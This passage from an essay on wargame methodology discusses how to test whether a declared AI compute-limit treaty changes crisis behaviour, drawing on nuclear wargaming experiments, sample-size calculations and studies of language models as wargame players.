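The time until an unmonitored run matches the old limit is about four times longer at the slowest rate than at the fastest, so the designer's guess at the rate matters a great deal. Players shouldn't have to guess the rate themselves, because two teams that assume different rates will disagree about whether the treaty still works.

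If nobody lowered Alvia and Berland's ceiling in the two years before their crisis, a run at the legal limit would be nine times as productive by then as one on the day the treaty was signed. To stay equally strict, a ceiling of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ over those two years. Otherwise, Alvia's generals could sincerely accuse Berland of breaking the spirit of the treaty even though Berland could prove it had kept to the letter. A real treaty would probably need a schedule for lowering the ceiling, or a committee with the power to do so, and the scenario's designers should specify which.

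### A pause that gets harder to keep

Computing power keeps growing during a pause, which creates a separate problem. Gan modelled two countries, one six months behind the other, that both stop making AI more capable but keep installing chips. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, the leader has only until the follower catches up to detect the violation and respond. The more chips the follower has installed, the faster it could catch up, even though neither country's AI has improved during the pause.

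In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the chips only doubles the pace of research, which therefore doubles every year. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still. After two years, it would need 5.74 months.

A shorter warning requires closer monitoring, which costs money. Gan calculates that the two countries gain enough from the pause to pay for the monitoring as long as the response window is at least 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months, and from then on the gains no longer cover the cost. Alvia and Berland would have passed that point about five months before their crisis.

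How long the agreement could last depends a good deal on the assumptions. It could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never start it if monitoring cost twice as much. If both sides also committed to a matched and verified programme of safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, the agreement could last 25.5 months. The pause in Plan A is meant to last 60 months.

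Gan's figures are illustrative and rest on assumptions about what each country gains and loses. The assumed lead matters especially, and people disagree about the real one. Scher and colleagues thought that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up, whereas Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year. A game designer has to choose a figure for the backstory, and that choice will affect how nervous the teams are even if the treaty's wording stays the same.

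In RAND's model, the threat of punishment weakens when rivals believe that AGI is near, because little time remains to punish a cheat, even if inspectors are sure to notice. The same compute limit is therefore a different premise in a game set nine months before AGI than in one set ten years before. With nine months left, players might break the treaty however good its inspections are. Participants in the Two Moonshots games also based their advice on how much time they thought was left.

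A limit that has to last five years will also span an American presidential election. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found elections disruptive, and noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. A control team could give the role to a new player after each election, which would also let the team see whether the new player keeps the previous player's promises.

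### More informative than a nuclear treaty, or less

These assumptions weaken some findings much more than others. If a compute game ends with 70 per cent of teams keeping the limit, that figure reflects the detection odds, the rate of algorithmic progress, the size of the lead and the time left until AGI, all of which the designer chose. The designer of a nuclear game also makes choices, but can check several of them against existing inspections and forces. A game with a stipulated compute limit is therefore less informative, probably much less, about whether rivals would keep an agreement than a game with a stipulated nuclear treaty.

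Games about compute limits are more useful than games about nuclear treaties for finding out what an agreement needs to contain. Experts have spent decades looking for gaps in nuclear treaties, and a new exercise may find only a few more. People have only begun to draft compute limits, so teams could discover in a single afternoon that the text doesn't say who may lower the limit, whether it covers companies that rent chips abroad, or what inspectors should look for after a run has finished. The Singapore Agreement revealed several such omissions even though amateurs wrote it in an online game. Designers can also fix these gaps without diplomatic consequences, since no government has signed anything.

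Participants in a nuclear game usually know the history and tend to rely on it, while many players in a compute game will have no settled idea of how a limit would work. They may accept a declared limit more readily than a declared nuclear treaty, which keeps the game focused on the question it was designed to study, but they will also take more of their ideas from the briefing. If the briefing says that inspectors arrive within ten days, few players will know enough to point out that a forbidden training run can take 28 hours.

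## How to test whether a declared agreement changes the result

If Alvia's players ask for inspectors under a declared compute limit, only a comparison with the no-limit version can show whether the limit led them to ask. Nobody appears to have published an exercise, on AI or nuclear weapons, that ran the same scenario with and without a declared treaty. Researchers have used this kind of comparison to study weapons, though, and their designs would also work for treaties.

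### Changing one thing

An experimental wargame is run as a controlled experiment. According to *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022), organisers must randomly assign players to versions of the game that differ in only one way, and run each version many times. They must also record moves in a form that needs little interpretation and avoid nudging players towards the result they expect.

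Random assignment would keep arms control enthusiasts from ending up mostly in the games with a treaty. Changing only one thing between games is hard. For example, when Britain and Norway told Torland's hosts to put security first, the site, the players and the inspectors' task also changed.

The SIGNAL wargame, which Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, developed with other institutions, tests whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Three players run the fictional countries Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds, scoring points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. In the control games, Green and Purple have only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the other games, they also have tailored ones, which are low-yield or disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. *Experimental Wargaming at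 Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) reports 210 control games and 216 with tailored weapons. The published analysis, *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023), reports 209 control games.

The tailored weapons made no detectable difference. Reddie and Goldblum's estimates imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games in both versions. The margin of error allows for anything from a decrease of about nine percentage points to an increase of about eight. Players knew which round was the last, so they could fire in it without fear of retaliation. When that round is excluded, the estimated increase in the odds of nuclear use with tailored weapons rises from 2 to 24 per cent, but it is still not statistically significant.

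Reddie and Goldblum also gave similar crises to survey respondents, who advised a fictional leader but did not face an opponent. In the survey, tailored weapons did significantly increase escalation. This is only one comparison, but it suggests being cautious when asking experts how a treaty would change their advice, because people may react more strongly to a feature they read about than to one they have to use.

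SIGNAL's rules let players make their own agreements. Some proposed promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and players made and broke alliances, so a game without a declared treaty can still contain agreements. In the no-limit version of the compute game, the designer has to decide whether Alvia and Berland may make an agreement to limit compute during the crisis. If they may, the control team should count how often they reach one.

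### A treaty on a sheet of paper

The International Crisis Wargame is a closer model for testing a declared treaty, because its organisers varied only the text of two handouts. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of Our State, whose nuclear-armed neighbour, Other State, had seized a disputed region. In a second, harsher scenario, Other State invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

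Every team received two handouts. One stated whether the team had a cyber weapon that could stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, and the other stated whether Other State had such a weapon against Our State. The organisers assigned the four combinations at random.

| Who has the cyber weapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
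|---|---|---|
| Our State only | 41% | 21% |
| Both states | 38% | 11% |
| Other State only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither state | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Schneider and colleagues found that the danger came from teams that were confident in their own cyber weapon, whereas many scholars had expected a state whose nuclear forces were vulnerable to hacking to be tempted to fire first. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent is only about six teams, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

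Several features of this design would suit a test of a declared treaty. Alvia's teams could all receive a one-page handout on agreements between the two states. One version would announce the compute limit, and the other would state that no agreement on computing power exists. Facilitators in the International Crisis Wargame were not allowed to add to a fixed script (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer 2021, *Wargaming as a Methodology*). The same rule would stop control teams from inventing different withdrawal clauses for the same treaty.

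The organisers also made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one would probably be. If it had not changed the result, they could have concluded that weaker weapons would not either. A first test of a compute limit should likewise declare a strong limit, with inspectors permanently on site.

Teams had no live opponent, and nobody ruled on what their moves achieved. This made their plans easy to compare, but this design can't show whether Berland would let inspectors in. Adding a Berland team would show that, but that team's decisions would vary from game to game, so the designer would need to run more games to see the treaty's effect.

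A treaty's backstory can change how players behave, whatever the treaty's terms. If only the declared version includes a near-collision at sea that frightened both governments into talking, its players may behave better because relations seem warmer. The no-limit version should therefore include the same near-collision and the same talks. The only difference should be that the talks fail to produce a treaty.

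In the version where teams negotiate a limit, those that reach one are probably more cautious than those that don't. Comparing only the successful negotiations with the no-limit games would therefore repeat the selection problem that makes the effects of real treaties hard to judge. The fair comparison is between all games assigned to negotiate, whether or not the players reached a deal, and all games assigned to another version.

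The designer can also take each text that players negotiate and declare it in force for a new pair of teams. Both pairs would face the crisis under identical terms, but only one would have negotiated them. If the pair that negotiated the text kept to it more often, part of the treaty's effect would come from having negotiated it. To make the test fair, the new pair should spend as long studying the text together as the first pair spent negotiating it. Only negotiations that succeed produce a text, so this comparison would leave out teams that fail to agree.

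### How many games it takes

Suppose the designer calls a game restrained if Alvia neither sabotages the data centre nor starts a giant training run of its own. The number of games needed depends on how much the treaty changes the share of restrained games. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting an effect that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that does (the power). A standard formula for the number of games in each version is:

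n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of restrained games in the two versions and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If 80 per cent of games are restrained with the treaty and 40 per cent without it, the expression in square brackets is 1.36 + 0.53, or 1.89. Squaring this gives 3.57, and dividing by 0.4² gives 22.3, so each version needs 23 games.

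The table assumes that 40 per cent of games are restrained without the treaty and that each game has ten players.

| Restrained games with the treaty | Games per version | Games for all three versions | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23 | 69 | 690 |
| 70% | 42 | 126 | 1,260 |
| 60% | 97 | 291 | 2,910 |
| 50% | 388 | 1,164 | 11,640 |

These figures are for comparing two versions. A designer who compares all three makes three tests, which raises the chance of at least one false positive to as much as 15 per cent. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold for each test raises the number of games needed per version from 23 to about 30, or from 97 to about 130.

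Most exercises fall far short of these numbers. The Heritage Foundation played each of its three policies once. The 15 plays of a US-China game that the Arms Control Association article drew on are a lot for a game with professional players, but too few for this test. Suppose the organisers had declared a treaty in seven of them and none in the other eight, and teams had shown restraint in six of the seven and three of the eight. Even if the treaty did nothing, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in eight.

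The International Crisis Wargame, with roughly 29 teams in each group, could reliably detect only large effects. Even SIGNAL would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change only if tailored weapons raised nuclear use from 73 per cent to about 84, or lowered it to about 60. Small samples also make findings of no effect hard to interpret. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which ran crisis games as a randomised trial in 2023, found that how far a rival had adopted AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. With few games, either the rival's AI did not matter or its effect was too small to detect.

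Recruiting enough players is the main practical obstacle. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) recall in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that thousands of people used the online version, but players complained of waiting several minutes because the three needed for a game were rarely online at once. Staff took turns logging in whenever someone needed an opponent. Most of the games used for research had paid players. Payment could probably also attract 2,910 people to a compute game, but not that many officials.

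A designer may need fewer games to detect a difference if each game records more than a yes or no. For example, the number of days Alvia's team waits before acting contains more information than whether it acts at all.

### What else to write down

A difference between versions shows that the treaty mattered but not why. Organisers can learn much more if they also keep the following records.

Somebody should record each time a player disputes the premise, what the player objected to and how the control team replied. If restraint is just as common in games with objections as in games without, disbelief is probably not producing the result. If restraint largely disappears when players object, the exercise may have measured their response to an unconvincing scenario more than to a treaty. Organisers should also ask all players afterwards what the briefing said about agreements, because players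 who missed the treaty can't have responded to it. Some may not have read the briefing, like the British players who skipped the minutes in Norway.

Organisers should also record whether players would have signed the text, because real treaties mostly bind governments that chose to join. They should ask before the crisis, since a player whose team has just broken the limit may claim never to have liked it. Asking only the teams with a treaty would add a second difference between the versions, so a questionnaire some weeks earlier could show all players several draft agreements, including this one. The organisers could then report the treaty's effect separately for teams that would have signed and teams that would have refused. This needs many more games, because if only a fifth of teams would sign, 97 games per version would include only about 19 with willing signatories.

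The record should include every attempt to cheat or withdraw, even failed ones, and any plan that a team discusses and drops, with its reasons. These notes show whether a team kept the limit because it valued it, expected to be caught, or ran out of time. In the no-limit version, the control team should log every training run that would have broken the ceiling. Without that count, nobody can tell how much of the compliance the treaty caused. SIGNAL's online version automatically recorded every move and chat message, including private ones, whereas note-takers at the board game could miss important remarks.

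Recording who played helps to separate the treaty's effect from the effect of who the players were. In the International Crisis Wargame, 71 per cent of players were American, 56 per cent were senior professionals and about 16 per cent had nuclear expertise. Reddie and Goldblum found that women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first in SIGNAL. With a few dozen games, chance could put noticeably more women in the version with a treaty and make the treaty look more effective than it was. Organisers of games about compute should also ask players how soon they expect AGI, because that belief affected the advice players gave in RAND's games.

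In the discussion after the game, players can explain reasons that their moves don't reveal. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that language models could search the transcripts for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions, and could check a scenario beforehand for implausible details that players might resist.

### Language models as players

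Language models can also play the game. A designer can run hundreds of games in hours and keep the briefing the same except for one sentence that changes between versions. This makes them tempting for a treaty test that needs 291 games.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, shows how much a small change to a wargame can matter. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a border crisis. When the players chose their own aims, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They again found a way out after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was then told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed.

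The authors suggest that a game's objectives may cause more of the escalation than the models' own tendencies do, though they acknowledge that a few runs of each set-up can't settle this. The finding is still a reason to give Alvia's players identical goals in every version of the compute game. If the declared version's card says "preserve the agreement" and the no-limit card says "stay ahead of Berland", the comparison will mostly measure the effect of the different goals.

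Other model-played games have been much more violent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crises against one another, over 329 turns. Panda and Reddie report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of those games. No model gave way or withdrew. Deadlines also changed who won. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. Payne's models picked moves from a list, while the players in the War on the Rocks games wrote their own, so the two sets of games are hard to compare.

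Panda and Reddie object that games between language models provide data about the models and not about people, whereas wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure. They suspect that models escalate partly because the available writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. If so, models might also undervalue an inspection clause, although nobody seems to have tested that. The War on the Rocks article defends studying machines on the grounds that people and AI systems may soon make such decisions together. This is a good reason to study model players, but it doesn't make them a substitute for human ones.

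Repeating a run doesn't remove a model's bias, but comparing several models shows how much the answer depends on the choice of model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 questions to each of eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation and 65 per cent of those about arms control.

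The arms control questions asked whether a state should cooperate with an agreement limiting nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM, a Chinese model, declined 72 per cent of the time, while ERNIE, another Chinese model, cooperated 59 per cent of the time. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both answers. In 14 of 24 responses the models did so, each time proposing to cooperate on conditions, which is how most real arms control works. A treaty test that offers only "comply" and "withdraw" would also miss conditional cooperation. The benchmark can't show what effect a treaty has, because it has no matching questions without an agreement. It also has no human answers for comparison.

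The first comparisons with people used older models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. A later version raised the number of experts to 214. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose eight. Conversations between the simulated players were oddly harmonious, and whether the models played pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

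For a treaty test, it matters whether changing the scenario affects models and people in the same way. In a wargame run by Lamparth and colleagues, both the experts and the models responded to how aggressively China behaved, and neither responded to how well the American crew was trained. The accuracy of an AI weapon affected the models' choices, but its effect on the experts was too weak to confirm. The models were therefore a reasonable guide to two of the three effects, but with only 21 expert teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect on the experts.

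The most direct successor, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compares six newer models with students, using the briefings and options from four classroom simulations. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. That is a poor sign for treaty games, where the important decisions come after the first move. The study did not include altered versions of the simulations, so it doesn't show whether the models would have responded to a change as the students did.

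*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to the design needed for this test. It compares a baseline game with versions that add more players, a known end point or communication. A declared treaty could be tested as another version. The paper does not aim to show that models behave like human decision-makers.

Models are therefore most useful before the human games begin. A designer could run the three compute versions a few hundred times with several models to find clauses that the two sides interpret differently and to choose one or two comparisons to test on people. If about 30 human games per version then showed effects in the same direction as the model runs, that would be some reason to trust the models on similar questions. If the effects went in the opposite direction, a designer who wants to know how governments would behave should rely on the human games.
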